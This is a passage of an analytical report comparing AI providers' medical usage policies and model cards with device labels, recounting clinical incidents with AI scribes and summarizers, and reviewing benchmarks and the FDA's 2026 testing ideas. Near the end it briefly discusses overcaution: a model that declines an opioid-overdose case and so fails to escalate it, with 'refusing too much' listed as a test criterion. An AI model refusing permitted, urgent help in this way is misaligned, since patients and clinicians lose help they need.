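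The product is also not for clinical use. OpenAI directs clinicians to ChatGPT for Clinicians and ChatGPT for Healthcare, which it describes as suitable for clinical settings. It says ChatGPT for Clinicians is meant to support, not replace, professional judgment. On the help page for ChatGPT for Healthcare, it writes that final decisions always remain with the clinician. OpenAI lists reasoning through differential diagnoses as a use for both products.

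That use is hard to reconcile with section 9 of the service terms. OpenAI could argue that the doctor makes the diagnosis and ChatGPT only helps with the reasoning. The company appears to rely on the US exclusion for decision-support software while denying that its product has any diagnostic use.

OpenAI is clearest about who may use its products, and it does more than a device manufacturer to enforce that limit. Glytec, which makes Glucommander, says the software is for trained medical staff, but this statement cannot stop anyone else on the ward from using it. To open a ChatGPT for Clinicians account, a person needs a National Provider Identifier, the number that US health providers use for billing, and a license that an outside company can verify. A license is still a rough guide to who can judge an insulin dose, and a dermatologist gets the same access as an intensive care doctor.

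ChatGPT for Healthcare is also open to administrators and support staff. A hospital can connect it to its own policies and care pathways, presumably including its insulin protocol, so that the answers reflect them. A hospital that does this supplies some of the limits that OpenAI left out.

Google's pages on MedGemma contain a similar tension. Google DeepMind's *High-dimensional medical imaging* states that the model's outputs are "not intended to directly inform clinical diagnosis", patient management or treatment recommendations, but also lists support for triage and clinical decisions among the model's uses. Elsewhere, Google describes MedGemma's image interpretation as not "yet clinical-grade", while the company's *Real-world clinical applications* showcases an eye-care project in India and an offline version for health workers in rural Uganda.

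The word "directly" matters because Google means its limits to apply to the model as developers download it, before they have adapted and validated it for a particular use. A health worker in Uganda who uses the adapted product has to rely on whatever limits its developer wrote. There are many such developers. In January 2026, Google Research's *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5* reported millions of downloads and hundreds of variants published by other people.

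### Model cards

Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* comes closer than any policy to the performance section of a device label. It covers models of two sizes, with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and compares them with the Gemma 3 models of the same size. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Test | Gemma 3, 4 billion | MedGemma, 4 billion | Gemma 3, 27 billion | MedGemma, 27 billion |
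|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina | 14.4 | 64.9 | 20.3 | 75.3 |
| Harder medical questions, text only (MedXpertQA) | 11.6 | 14.2 | 15.7 | 23.7 |
| Questions about synthetic patient records | 70.9 | 67.6 | 84.2 | 90.5 |

The figures in the last column are for the version that handles both text and images. Medical training helped much more with eye photographs than with the harder questions, where the gain was only modest. On patient records, the smaller medical model did slightly worse than the general model it was built from. A developer choosing a model to read patient records could use that information, but no usage policy includes this kind of detail.

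Google reports the results by task and type of image but doesn't break them down by patients' age, sex or other illnesses. Developers cannot tell from them whether the model is less reliable for people in their seventies or people with kidney failure. One of the test sets, on medicine in Africa, had only 25 questions.

The safety results are less informative. Google says it tested for "general medical harms", but it reports safe levels of performance only for child safety, content safety and representational harms such as stereotyping. It also says that the models produced minimal policy violations and that most of the test prompts were in English.

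Google states in its *MedGemma 1.5 model card* that it has not evaluated the model for multi-turn conversations, and warns that the model may be more sensitive than Gemma 3 to how a prompt is worded. The first limit is probably the most useful in any of the documents, because a developer can tell when it applies. For example, a doctor who asks a chatbot built on MedGemma 1.5 a follow-up question is already using the model beyond what Google tested.

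### Comparison with a device label

The table compares the providers' documents with the main fields of a device label and also includes enforcement. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it covers policies, terms and product pages but not technical reports on their models.

| Field | ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Clinicians | Health in ChatGPT | Anthropic's Usage Policy | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
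| Indication | Partly stated: tasks, but no diseases | Partly stated: explaining results and trends | Absent | Partly stated: a starting point for health software |
| Population | Absent | Partly stated: the account holder | Absent | Absent |
| User | Stated: verified clinicians, or staff of a health organization | Stated: US consumers | Partly stated: a qualified reviewer for medical recommendations | Stated: developers |
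| Contraindications | Partly stated: images and signals, for ChatGPT for Healthcare only | Partly stated: emergencies and clinical use | Absent | Partly stated: direct clinical use without validation and adaptation |
| Required inputs | Absent | Absent: connecting records is optional | Absent | Partly stated: file formats and sizes, not facts about the patient |
| Performance by subgroup | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent: results by task and image type only |
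| Residual risks | Partly stated: advice to verify answers | Absent | Partly stated: may not suit every use | Partly stated: possible errors, untested conversations |
| Notice of changes | Partly stated: dated terms and a policy changelog | Partly stated: release notes | Partly stated: announcements of some past changes | Partly stated: version numbers |
| Enforcement | Stated: loss of access or other penalties | Stated: loss of access or other penalties | Stated: warnings, limits, suspension or termination | Stated: termination and deletion of all copies |

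Some of the partial marks are generous. OpenAI's changelog goes back to 2021, but it records only changes to the rules, so a doctor would not learn from it that a new model answers questions about insulin differently. Google reserves the right to update MedGemma and does not promise notice, but a developer who has downloaded a version can keep using it.

### Why usage policies differ from labels

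The table's rows on enforcement and subgroups reflect the different purposes of labels and usage policies. A label describes a use for which the manufacturer is supposed to have evidence, and a regulator can act against the manufacturer if the product or its advertising departs from that use. A usage policy divides responsibility between a provider and its customers, and the provider enforces it against the customers. If the 70-year-old's glucose fell dangerously low, the first question under a label would be whether the device had worked as described, while under a usage policy it would be whether a qualified person had reviewed the dose.

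Google makes developers solely responsible for deciding whether MedGemma is appropriate for their use, and requires them to cover Google's losses if that use injures someone. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's revised policies, which include rules about licensed professionals, as closely aligned with recent state laws. Illinois, for example, prohibits therapy through AI unless a licensed professional delivers it.

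Such policies are also hard to enforce. OpenAI and Anthropic monitor use of their services, but a conversation about an insulin dose looks much the same whether or not a doctor later reviews it properly. Google can see even less once a developer downloads MedGemma and runs it on a hospital's own computers.

Medical device law gives providers a reason to keep their documents vague. If OpenAI stated that ChatGPT was suitable for adjusting insulin doses in adults without kidney failure, doctors would find the statement far more useful than section 9, but it would also be strong evidence that OpenAI intended ChatGPT to be used as a medical device. A provider that describes its model's medical limits precisely therefore takes on more legal risk than one that disclaims medical use altogether.

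### The providers' case

Providers have a good argument against writing a conventional label. A list of approved uses for a general-purpose model would be either too long to read or too short to cover what clinicians ask. Anthropic's policy avoids this problem by regulating a kind of decision, so one rule about treatment and dose covers all current and future drugs. A list of excluded patients would also be guesswork without evidence of harm, and the FDA tells manufacturers in its labeling guidance to base contraindications on known hazards.

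It is also reasonable to expect hospitals to do some of the testing because, unlike a provider, a hospital knows its patients, its insulin protocol and the other software its doctors use.

OpenAI can also argue that its health products and tests narrow the gap. More than 260 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries helped it develop ChatGPT Health, commenting on the model's outputs over 600,000 times. Its HealthBench benchmark scores answers against criteria that physicians wrote, including whether the model refers a person to a clinician when it should. HealthBench is therefore more relevant to care than a multiple-choice exam. MedGemma's model card also helps, because it shows developers which tasks the model does badly.

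These arguments justify omitting a complete list of uses better than they justify omitting results for particular groups of patients. A provider can test common questions without anticipating every question. Treatment and drug information make up nearly half of physicians' queries to OpenEvidence, and kidney failure, pregnancy and childhood are familiar reasons for changing a dose. A provider could measure its model's dosing errors in those groups once and publish the figures. At present, each hospital has to run much the same tests on a model that the provider may replace a few months later. A high average score on HealthBench is not a substitute for these results, because a model can score well overall and still make frequent mistakes in a small group of patients.

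### Limits in the instructions an agent reads

Even a well-written limit has no effect if nobody opens the document containing it during the work. The same problem arises with AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and can load written instructions for each one. In *Scientific Agent Skills*, Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) examined their own library of 163 "skills", each a folder built around an instruction file for a particular kind of scientific work, such as designing a study or drafting a clinical report.

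A search of all 163 instruction files, with each result checked by hand, found 10 with an explicit clause limiting their scope. The true number may be higher, because the search could have missed unusual wording.

The total understates the library's caution because it includes skills that hardly need a clinical disclaimer, such as one for drawing graphs. In the medical categories, which are more informative, explicit limits appeared in five of the nine skills for clinical, regulatory and translational research, and in two of the six for medical imaging, neuroscience and pathology. The clinical reporting skill has one of the stronger limits. It marks its output as a draft that is not for clinical use, and instructs the agent to stop if the facts lack a source or no qualified person is available to review them.

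The library's general description, its README file, restricts imaging and pathology work to research. But an agent loads the instruction file, not the README, and a user who installs a single skill by name may never see the README either. Kassis and colleagues did not test whether agents obey the limits they do read. A doctor using ChatGPT may likewise miss section 9, which is on a separate page from the chat window.

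## Clinical incidents in which a stated limit did not hold

By October 2024, more than 30,000 clinicians were using a note-taking tool built on Whisper, a speech-recognition model that its developer, OpenAI, advised against using in high-risk settings. In that case and three others, from Texas and England, a written limit did not hold somewhere between the developer and the patient. All four involve software that writes or summarizes medical records, perhaps because errors in records can be found later. A patient can find a false diagnosis in a file after months, but a chatbot's bad advice about an insulin dose may leave no trace except a low glucose reading.

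### Whisper and Nabla

In the model card for *Whisper* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, OpenAI names AI researchers as the main intended users and recommends against use in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts". OpenAI warns that transcripts may contain words nobody spoke, and urges developers to test the model in their own setting before they deploy it. Developers can download Whisper for free or pay to use it through OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI concedes in the card that once a model is public, nobody can restrict it to its intended uses.

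OpenAI set a firmer limit for paying customers. Fox, in *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that its usage policies prohibited certain high-stakes uses of the paid service, while the model card only made recommendations. Neither document makes clear whether it covers medical notes. A company could argue that writing up an appointment is not decision-making, because the decisions come later, when a doctor reads the note and prescribes something. Both documents were also addressed to developers, so a doctor using a finished product had little reason to know about either.

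*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often Whisper invents text. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of recorded interviews into 13,140 clips of about one sentence each. In the interviews, people talked about their lives or retold fairy tales, and some of them had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers ran the clips through Whisper in April and May 2023. Invented text tended to change from one run to the next, so they looked for clips whose two transcripts differed and were longer than what the person had said, then checked those by hand.

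Researchers found that Whisper had invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%. When one speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper added cooking instructions that differed each time. Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38% contained material the researchers considered harmful, such as violence, a made-up relationship or health condition, or a link to a website. The true rate of invented text was probably higher than 1.4%, because the method missed any invention that was the same in both runs.

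The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Silence is a likely reason for the difference, because Whisper seems to fill gaps in speech with text. Stretches with no speech or only very faint speech made up about 41% of the recording time for speakers with aphasia and 15% for the others. This is a weakness in a hospital tool, which will have to transcribe stroke patients.

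The 1.4% error rate is for clips that averaged only ten seconds. If errors fell at random, a 15-minute recording would have roughly a 70% chance of containing at least one piece of invented text. This helps explain why a University of Michigan researcher told the Associated Press that he had found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings. The 70% figure is not an estimate for medical notes, because the interviews were not consultations and Whisper improved quickly. By December 2023, only 12 of the 187 clips still produced invented text.

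The problem persists, though. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech, when the transcripts should have been blank.

*OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), an Associated Press investigation, brought the medical use of Whisper to public attention. Schellmann also co-wrote the Koenecke study, so the two sources are not independent. The company Nabla had built a Whisper-based tool that transcribed and summarized appointments. Forty health systems used it, including Children's Hospital Los Angeles, and Nabla estimated that it had transcribed seven million visits. The tool erased the original audio for what Nabla called data safety reasons. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer,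 objected that "you can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth".

Nabla (2024) replied that, because of Whisper's known weaknesses, it had spent three years and $5 million training its own model, starting from Whisper and using 7,000 hours of medical recordings. Nabla's software writes a note from the raw transcript, splits the note into single facts, and uses a language model to check each fact against the transcript and other information about the patient. The raw transcript does not go into the patient's record. Clinicians see reminders to review and edit the note, and can choose to keep the audio if their employer and the patient agree.

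The fact check is a sensible safeguard against a note that departs from the transcript. It is much weaker against words the speech model added that nobody said, because those words are already in the transcript and will seem to confirm the note. The other information about the patient might reveal that a drug or diagnosis is false, but only if it conflicts with the transcript.

Two days later, Nabla (2024) reported in a second post that its model had invented no text on the study's 187 problem clips. This result offers limited reassurance because Koenecke and colleagues chose those clips after Whisper had failed on them in the spring of 2023, and by December Whisper itself no longer invented text on 175 of them. A different model may have different weaknesses, which a new set of medical recordings would be more likely to reveal.

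Burke and Schellmann report no patient injuries, and they point out that the effects are hard to know because appointments are confidential. According to Nabla, users had sometimes reported transcription errors across nine million encounters but had never reported invented text as a significant issue. That is some evidence that bizarre inventions are rare or that clinicians catch them. It is weaker evidence about plausible inventions, such as an extra symptom, because a doctor at the end of a long clinic might not notice them.

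OpenAI's warning reached Nabla, which retrained the model and added checks in response. Clinicians instead got a reminder to review each note, but by default they had no recording and had to check it from memory.

### Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes hospital patients' conditions and treatment for staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending patient data to Pieces in real time. The stated limit was an advertised "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. The hospitals that bought the software could see this figure, but it is unclear how many of the doctors reading the summaries saw it.

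In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with the company. His investigators had concluded that the accuracy figures "were likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about how safe the products were. The settlement was based on the state's law against deceptive trade practices, not on medical device law.

Pieces denies any wrongdoing. The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* includes the company's statement that it reported its error rate accurately and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. According to Pieces, the agreement concerns only how it reported the rate, does not mention the safety of its products, and came with no evidence that the public was ever at risk. The company also said the industry has no common scale for classifying such errors in hospital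 summaries.

Pieces graded errors on an independently developed scale, so its rate for severe errors could be tiny even if milder ones were common. A hospital would need to know what counted as severe, who did the grading, and whether the 100,000 referred to summaries, sentences or something else. The HIPAA Journal's account calls the figure just an "error rate", and a busy reader at a hospital might remember it that way too.

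The figure would also take a lot of work to establish. By a standard statistical rule, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 randomly sampled outputs and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000. A company can use a smaller sample if it relies on a model of how errors occur, but then the hospital needs to see that model.

Pieces paid no penalty. For five years it must define any accuracy measure it advertises and explain how it calculated the result. It must also give customers documentation on:

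- the types of data and models used to train its products
- the products' intended purpose and uses
- known or reasonably knowable limitations, including risks to patients and clinicians
- misuses that make inaccurate output or injury more likely

This is close to what the FDA recommends for decision-support software that device law doesn't cover, except that Texas can enforce it. But the agreement binds only Pieces, which after a year can ask the attorney general to end it.

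Nobody has documented harm to a patient. If the attorney general was right, the failure occurred during the sale, when a hospital decides how much checking its staff will have to do. An advertised rate of one severe error in 100,000 suggests that very little checking is needed.

### A false diabetes diagnosis in London

In 2025 a healthy London man in his mid-twenties received a letter inviting him to an eye screening for people with diabetes, which he did not have. Nolan (2025) reviewed his records in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*. One entry, marked as "generated by Annie AI", stated that he had type 2 diabetes and listed medications with doses. It also described chest pain and shortness of breath from "likely angina due to coronary artery disease". He had gone to the hospital with severe tonsillitis, which the entry did not mention.

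Annie is a product of Anima Health, a British company whose software helps practices process incoming documents. The entry listed the hospital letter's source as "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City". These details look like filler from a sample document, though nobody has publicly explained where they came from.

Annie was registered as a class I device, the lowest-risk class in Britain, and clinicians must review the output of AI tools in that class before anyone acts on it or adds it to a record. The practice's staff knew about the requirement. Matthew Noble, a doctor who represented the National Health Service, told Nolan that Anima only suggests codes and a summary, and that a person must review every document.

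Anima did not answer Nolan's questions, so the only official account is Noble's. He said the staff member who summarized records had spotted the mistake and begun correcting it, but was distracted and accidentally saved the original version. Noble called this a "one-off case of human error". Another NHS worker disagreed, saying such slips are "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

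The second view explains the cause more convincingly. People who review hundreds of documents will sometimes save the wrong version, and how much that matters depends on what that version contains. There is also no way to tell whether the case was a one-off. It came to light because a young man knew he did not have diabetes and a nurse looked through his history with him. An older patient with several illnesses might have accepted the diagnosis.

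The documented harm was small, an evening's worry and an unnecessary screening invitation. The entry could have done more damage in an emergency, when a doctor might have relied on its list of drugs or its account of heart disease. The words "generated by Annie AI" helped the patient trace the error afterward, but they did not show whether a person had approved the text, and the false diagnosis apparently still triggered the screening letter.

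### NHS England's warning and the errors of 2026

In June 2025, a month before Nolan's article, NHS England wrote to family doctors and hospitals about AI scribes, which write up consultations. It warned that unapproved software that fell short of minimum standards could put patients at risk, and that some uses could breach data protection rules. The warning concerned products already in use and included no count of injuries or errors. Wes Streeting, then health minister, had said he had heard "down the pub" that some clinicians were using scribes before their employers had approved them, which suggests that little was known about the scale of unapproved use.

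Brendan Delaney, a family doctor and professor of medical informatics at Imperial College London, told Nolan that a tool which summarizes a conversation, instead of just recording it, takes on a medical device purpose. Most scribes in common use were then in class I, and he knew of at least one company, and suspected many more, now rushing to qualify for the stricter class IIa. (The regulator's guidance of July 2026 later took a narrower view, and left tools that only summarize for a clinician's review outside device law.)

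NHS England published a registry of scribe suppliers in January 2026. According to *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story* (Hassey and Gooch, 2026), suppliers certify for themselves that they meet the standards for clinical safety, technology and data protection. A practice choosing a product from the registry can see this declaration, but it is not an outside test of the notes.

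That August, Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, warned that scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong. Twenty-seven products were in use across the health service in England, and patients were often the ones who noticed the mistakes, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. In one case, a scribe replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one. In another, the summary left out a consultant's instruction for the patient to request a repeat prescription of migraine medication.

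Neither account reports an injury, but a patient who relied on the faulty documents could have taken the wrong drug or run out of the right one. The failure resembles the one in London. Either no clinician read the notes properly or the clinicians who did read them missed the errors, and it was left to the patient to catch them. Patients are poorly placed to do this. They may notice that a listed drug is one they have never taken, but they are less likely to remember an instruction that the letter leaves out.

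### Incident reports and error rates

None of these incidents shows how often such errors occur. Healthwatch collected cases that people had noticed and reported, but there is no count of all the notes that the 27 products wrote. For Nabla, there are nine million encounters but no independent count of the mistakes in them. Comparing the two would also be meaningless because the products and the ways of finding errors differ.

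ECRI, a US patient safety organization, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Such reports can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for, such as a reviewer saving the wrong draft. But a rise in reports might reflect more errors, more use of AI or just more awareness of the network.

Measuring a scribe's error rate requires knowing what the note should contain. *One note in three*, an August 2026 preprint by Sebastian Fox and three colleagues, reports running 142 consultations, including mock ones, through three commercial scribes. Its title refers to the main result, which depends on how the researchers defined and counted an error. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) recounts an example in which a clinician suggested a thumb splint and then settled on a wrist brace, but one scribe recorded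 that the clinician had applied the thumb splint.

That example differs from Whisper's inventions because the clinician did mention the thumb splint, so a search of the transcript would have found support for it. The scribe misidentified what was decided in the conversation.

Hassey and Gooch report that the evaluation behind the NHS's support for AI scribes covered more than 17,000 patient encounters. The results they cite are about time: appointments were 8.2% shorter, and clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients. If the evaluators had also compared a few hundred randomly chosen notes with recordings, they would have had an error rate for real consultations.

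### Where a runtime notice could have helped

Whisper is the clearest case of a limit that the clinician never saw, and the most promising one for a runtime notice. It invents text mostly around silences, which software can measure. Nabla could have marked any sentence in a note that came from a part of the recording with little or no speech, and the doctor, having just seen the patient, would have known whether anyone had said it.

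More precise detection may also be possible. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, examined Whisper's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes sound. A fairly simple rule could use them to separate cases in which the model invented text from cases in which it did not. By adjusting the activations, the researchers cut the share of non-speech recordings for which large-v3 invented text from 86.88% to 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. (The starting rate is far above the 40.3% in the other test of the same version, presumably because the recordings or methods differed.)

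Where this works, it is better than a notice because the false text never appears. The remaining 27% is still a lot, and the test used recordings without speech. Many of the invented passages that Koenecke and colleagues found came after a correctly transcribed sentence in the same clip, so a developer would have to show that a detector for medical use works on those clips too. The detector would also have to come from a company with access to the model's internals, which Nabla had but a hospital that buys a finished product normally does not.

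A notice would have done less about the advertising at Pieces, because hospitals choose a product and decide how carefully staff should check it long before a doctor opens a summary. The advertised error rate influences both decisions, and the disclosures that Texas required go to the hospitals that make them. A company that believes severe errors occur less than once in 100,000 outputs also has little reason to build a warning for them, and doctors who had heard the figure might dismiss the warning as a false alarm.

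In London the reviewer had already seen that the summary was wrong, so a notice saying so would have added nothing. The software needed a barrier when the entry was saved. It could have refused to file an entry with a nonexistent postcode, or with diagnoses that were not in the hospital's letter, until someone dealt with the mismatch. UpDoc's insulin software similarly locks after a patient reports an unexpected symptom.

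In the Healthwatch cases, a notice might well have caught the swapped drug. Software can hold a list of drug names that people often confuse and ask the clinician to confirm which one they meant. The missing instruction about migraine medication is harder to catch because the letter has no sentence to highlight. A second program would have to identify the instructions in the consultation and check that each one is in the letter, and it could miss the same instruction that the scribe did.

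## Competence boundaries and how regulators might test them

The AI scribes in England that replaced one drug name with another were doing the job their makers sold them for, so no statement of intended use would have kept them out of those consultations. To prevent the errors, a hospital would have needed to know the scribe's competence boundary, which separates the consultations it handles correctly from those it gets wrong. In August 2026 the FDA published ideas for testing devices that use generative AI, and some of these ideas come close to testing for such a boundary.

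### Reliability and stated use

To draw a competence boundary, somebody has to decide how to group cases, what counts as an error, and how many errors are acceptable.

Suppose a company sells an insulin adviser for adults and has measured how often it gives dangerous doses to different patients. With invented results, four patients might fall as follows:

| | Reliable | Unreliable |
|---|---|---|
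| In scope | A 45-year-old with type 2 diabetes and healthy kidneys | A 70-year-old with kidney failure |
| Out of scope | A 17-year-old of adult size with healthy kidneys | A newborn |

The intended-use statement is enough to place a patient in the correct row of this table, but only performance data can show which column is correct. The 70-year-old is in the most danger because nothing in the statement gives the doctor a reason to hesitate. The 17-year-old loses out because the statement excludes a patient whom the software would have served well.

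Grouping the patients matters because an overall average can hide a bad result in one group. Suppose the hospital accepts at most two dangerous doses per 1,000 patients, and 5% of its patients have kidney failure. The adviser gives 20 dangerous doses per 1,000 patients with kidney failure and 0.5 per 1,000 for everyone else. The overall rate is about 1.5 per 1,000, so the adviser passes, although its rate for patients with kidney failure is ten times the limit.

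### Why the boundary is hard to write down

Glucommander takes a few numbers, so a tester can sample the whole range of each. A doctor who types a question into a chatbot may mention dialysis, steroids and a refused meal, or may leave all of them out. Ten yes-or-no facts about a patient make 1,024 combinations, so testing each with 100 cases would take more than 100,000 cases. Testing different wordings of each question would add more. The FDA acknowledges that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

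Answers are also hard to score because they can be partly right. A reply about insulin can give the right dose but the wrong interval for checking glucose. The task can change during a long conversation. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) gives the example of a tool that starts with general information and gradually becomes more directive.

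The competence boundary can also change over time. The device's maker may change the model's instructions, document retrieval or answer filters. The developer of the foundation model (the FDA's term for a general-purpose model on which others build) may also update it, perhaps without telling the device's maker. A hospital that tested its insulin adviser in March may therefore be using different software by June. Even an update that raises the model's average score can make it worse for one group of patients.

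One remedy is to rerun a fixed set of test cases every night and look for changes. The consultancy Innolitics proposed this to the FDA in 2024, as it recounts in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The method would detect changes only in the kinds of cases the set contains. If the set had no patients with kidney failure, the hospital would not find out that the model's answers about such patients had changed.

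### Where current models fail

Most medical benchmarks produce a single score, which cannot show where a model's competence ends. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes Med Evidence Bench, which is more useful because it breaks results down by task and by type of illness.

Physicians built 1,536 items from Chinese-language materials. Of these, 319 are multiple-choice questions about what a guideline recommends. Another 852 are short scenarios that state the clinical question and supply the facts needed to answer it. The remaining 365 each present a real, anonymized laboratory report with little context, and the model has to notice the problem without being told what it is. A model's score is the share of available points it earns, and it gets no points for an item on which it makes a safety-critical error.

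The researchers tested eight general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6-sol, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and two medical products, OpenEvidence and the Chinese model Baichuan-M4. Every system answered at least 311 of the 319 guideline questions correctly. Scores fell to between 29% and 66% on the scenarios and between 18% and 45% on the laboratory reports. Part of the drop comes from the question format rather than difficulty, since it is easier to score well on multiple-choice questions than on open answers with many criteria.

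For the laboratory reports, the researchers also scored each step of the reasoning:

| Step | Mean score, % | Range across the ten systems, % |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the clinical information | 77.0 | 58.3–88.0 |
| Calculating | 39.2 | 19.1–62.4 |
| Matching the case to evidence | 16.5 | 9.0–34.4 |
| Applying the evidence | 36.6 | 20.7–70.2 |
| Making a recommendation | 16.0 | 8.2–24.6 |
| Avoiding listed critical errors | 95.5 | 92.6–98.2 |

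The systems mostly read the report correctly and seldom made the dangerous errors on the researchers' list, but their recommendations earned few of the available points. This does not mean that 84% of the recommendations were wrong, because answers lose points for omissions. When the researchers asked two of the models for longer answers, both scored higher. A model also had to name a supporting source to earn points for matching evidence, so it could give sound advice without earning those points. A model can also avoid a listed error by committing to very little.

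The breakdown by illness is more relevant to the insulin case. Scores varied most for kidney disease, from 12% for the weakest system to 77% for Baichuan-M4, with OpenEvidence at 66%. A doctor therefore cannot generalize about how well AI handles kidney patients. All the systems scored poorly on disorders of salts, fluids and acidity, from 8% to 21%. That weakness is worrying in an insulin adviser because insulin affects potassium. In the short scenarios, nine of the ten systems scored lowest in obstetrics and gynecology.

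These results are still too coarse to serve as a competence boundary. The 365 reports cover 53 conditions, or about seven each, and the especially poor average for autoimmune disease, 2%, comes from six reports. An automated grader marked the answers. It agreed well with three physicians on one model's answers to the laboratory reports, but the researchers did not check it on the scenarios. The physicians themselves agreed least about whether a model had applied evidence correctly. Zhao and colleagues also caution that their findings do not establish clinical effectiveness. No doctor used the answers to treat anyone, so the benchmark cannot measure how many mistakes a doctor would have caught.

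Rankings also vary between tests. The general-purpose models beat two medical tools in the NYU Langone comparison, but Zhao and colleagues cite a study by Feng and colleagues in which a specialized tool came first when physicians from the matching specialty graded answers to real questions from practice. In Med Evidence Bench itself, OpenEvidence came seventh on the scenarios and first on the laboratory reports. A hospital choosing a system would do better to compare results on its intended tasks than to rely on an overall ranking.

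### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA sets out its ideas in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper dated August 18, 2026, in which it asks 26 questions. The paper is not draft or final guidance, and the FDA proposes no policy change in it. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA issued a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and key guidance followed years later, so a formal policy might not come soon.

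The paper also covers only medical devices and does not settle which uses of generative AI count as devices. A provider whose chatbot falls outside device law would not have to take any of the tests.

#### Two axes of risk

The FDA would judge each function of a device on two scales. One is how independently the function acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on it:

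- giving information that does not direct anyone, such as a risk score for a future heart attack
- directing an action, such as strongly urging a patient to seek emergency care
- taking an action under a clinician's supervision
- taking an action with full autonomy

The other scale measures how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong output. Software that autonomously prescribed antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would therefore rank below software that autonomously started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Software that only gives advice can also rank high. Innolitics reports that the FDA puts advice on adjusting long-acting insulin near the top of the harm scale and advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy near the bottom.

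An insulin rate for the 70-year-old would direct an action that could have severe consequences. In the FDA's view, adding a line that tells the reader to consult a doctor would not make the output less directive. The agency is also considering whether a function poses more risk when generalists use it than when specialists do. That would matter for a tool like OpenEvidence, because many of its users ask about fields other than their own.

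Covington notes that the FDA does not match positions on the two scales to its existing device classes or specify how much evidence each position would require. A company could therefore place its product on both scales and still not know what to submit.

#### Testing the device as configured

Under the FDA's approach, a manufacturer would test "the final user-facing device, as configured", not the foundation model alone. The law firm WSGR explains that prompts, retrieval, guardrails, workflow and the user interface can all affect performance. A model that does well on kidney questions in a benchmark may do worse once a developer connects it to an outdated insulin protocol, or better once a developer limits it to a good one.

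This is the right thing to test, but it makes testing more expensive because two products built on the same model would each need their own results. The principle is also hard to apply to products that customers configure themselves. If each hospital connects its own care pathways to ChatGPT for Healthcare, there may be as many configurations as hospitals.

#### The ten elements

The manufacturer would start with benchmarking, meaning repeatable tests outside clinical care. The FDA proposes ten elements, from which a manufacturer would choose according to the device's intended use and risk. Innolitics gives the list with its codes:

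| Code | Element | What a test would examine |
|---|---|---|
| S.1 | Recognizing danger and escalating | Speed of escalation as a case develops; false reassurance; escalating too little or too much |
| S.2 | Staying within scope | Adversarial prompts, emotional manipulation, conversations that drift; refusing too much |
| S.3 | Calibration, uncertainty and deferral | False confidence about contested or outdated information |
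| E.1 | Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions, special populations |
| E.2 | Gathering and analyzing information | Missing diagnoses, follow-up questions, settling on an answer too early |
| E.3 | Numbers and measurements | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| E.4 | Communication | Health literacy, empathy, coercive language, automation bias |
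| R.1 | Robustness | Repeated runs, rewording, order of inputs, long conversations |
| R.2 | Performance in subgroups | Demographics, dialects, accents, literacy |
| A.1 | Conduct of agents | Safe planning, noticing failed tools, asking a human before irreversible steps |

Element E.3 would fill the gap in the Glucommander summary almost exactly, because it includes doses adjusted for kidney function. S.2 and S.3 matter most for boundaries. Scope maintenance (S.2) concerns the bottom row of the table of insulin patients, and whether an adviser for adults declines to dose a newborn even when a frightened parent pleads with it. Calibration and deferral (S.3) concern the column of unreliable cases. A device is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, and it should hand over a case when its answer is likely to be wrong.

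The Weissman experiment was in effect a test of S.2. Its opioid overdose scenario suggests that S.2 can conflict with S.1, because a model that kept to its permitted role by declining to answer would have failed to escalate a life-threatening case. To pass both, a device would have to recognize the overdose and direct the clinician to emergency help without taking over the treatment.

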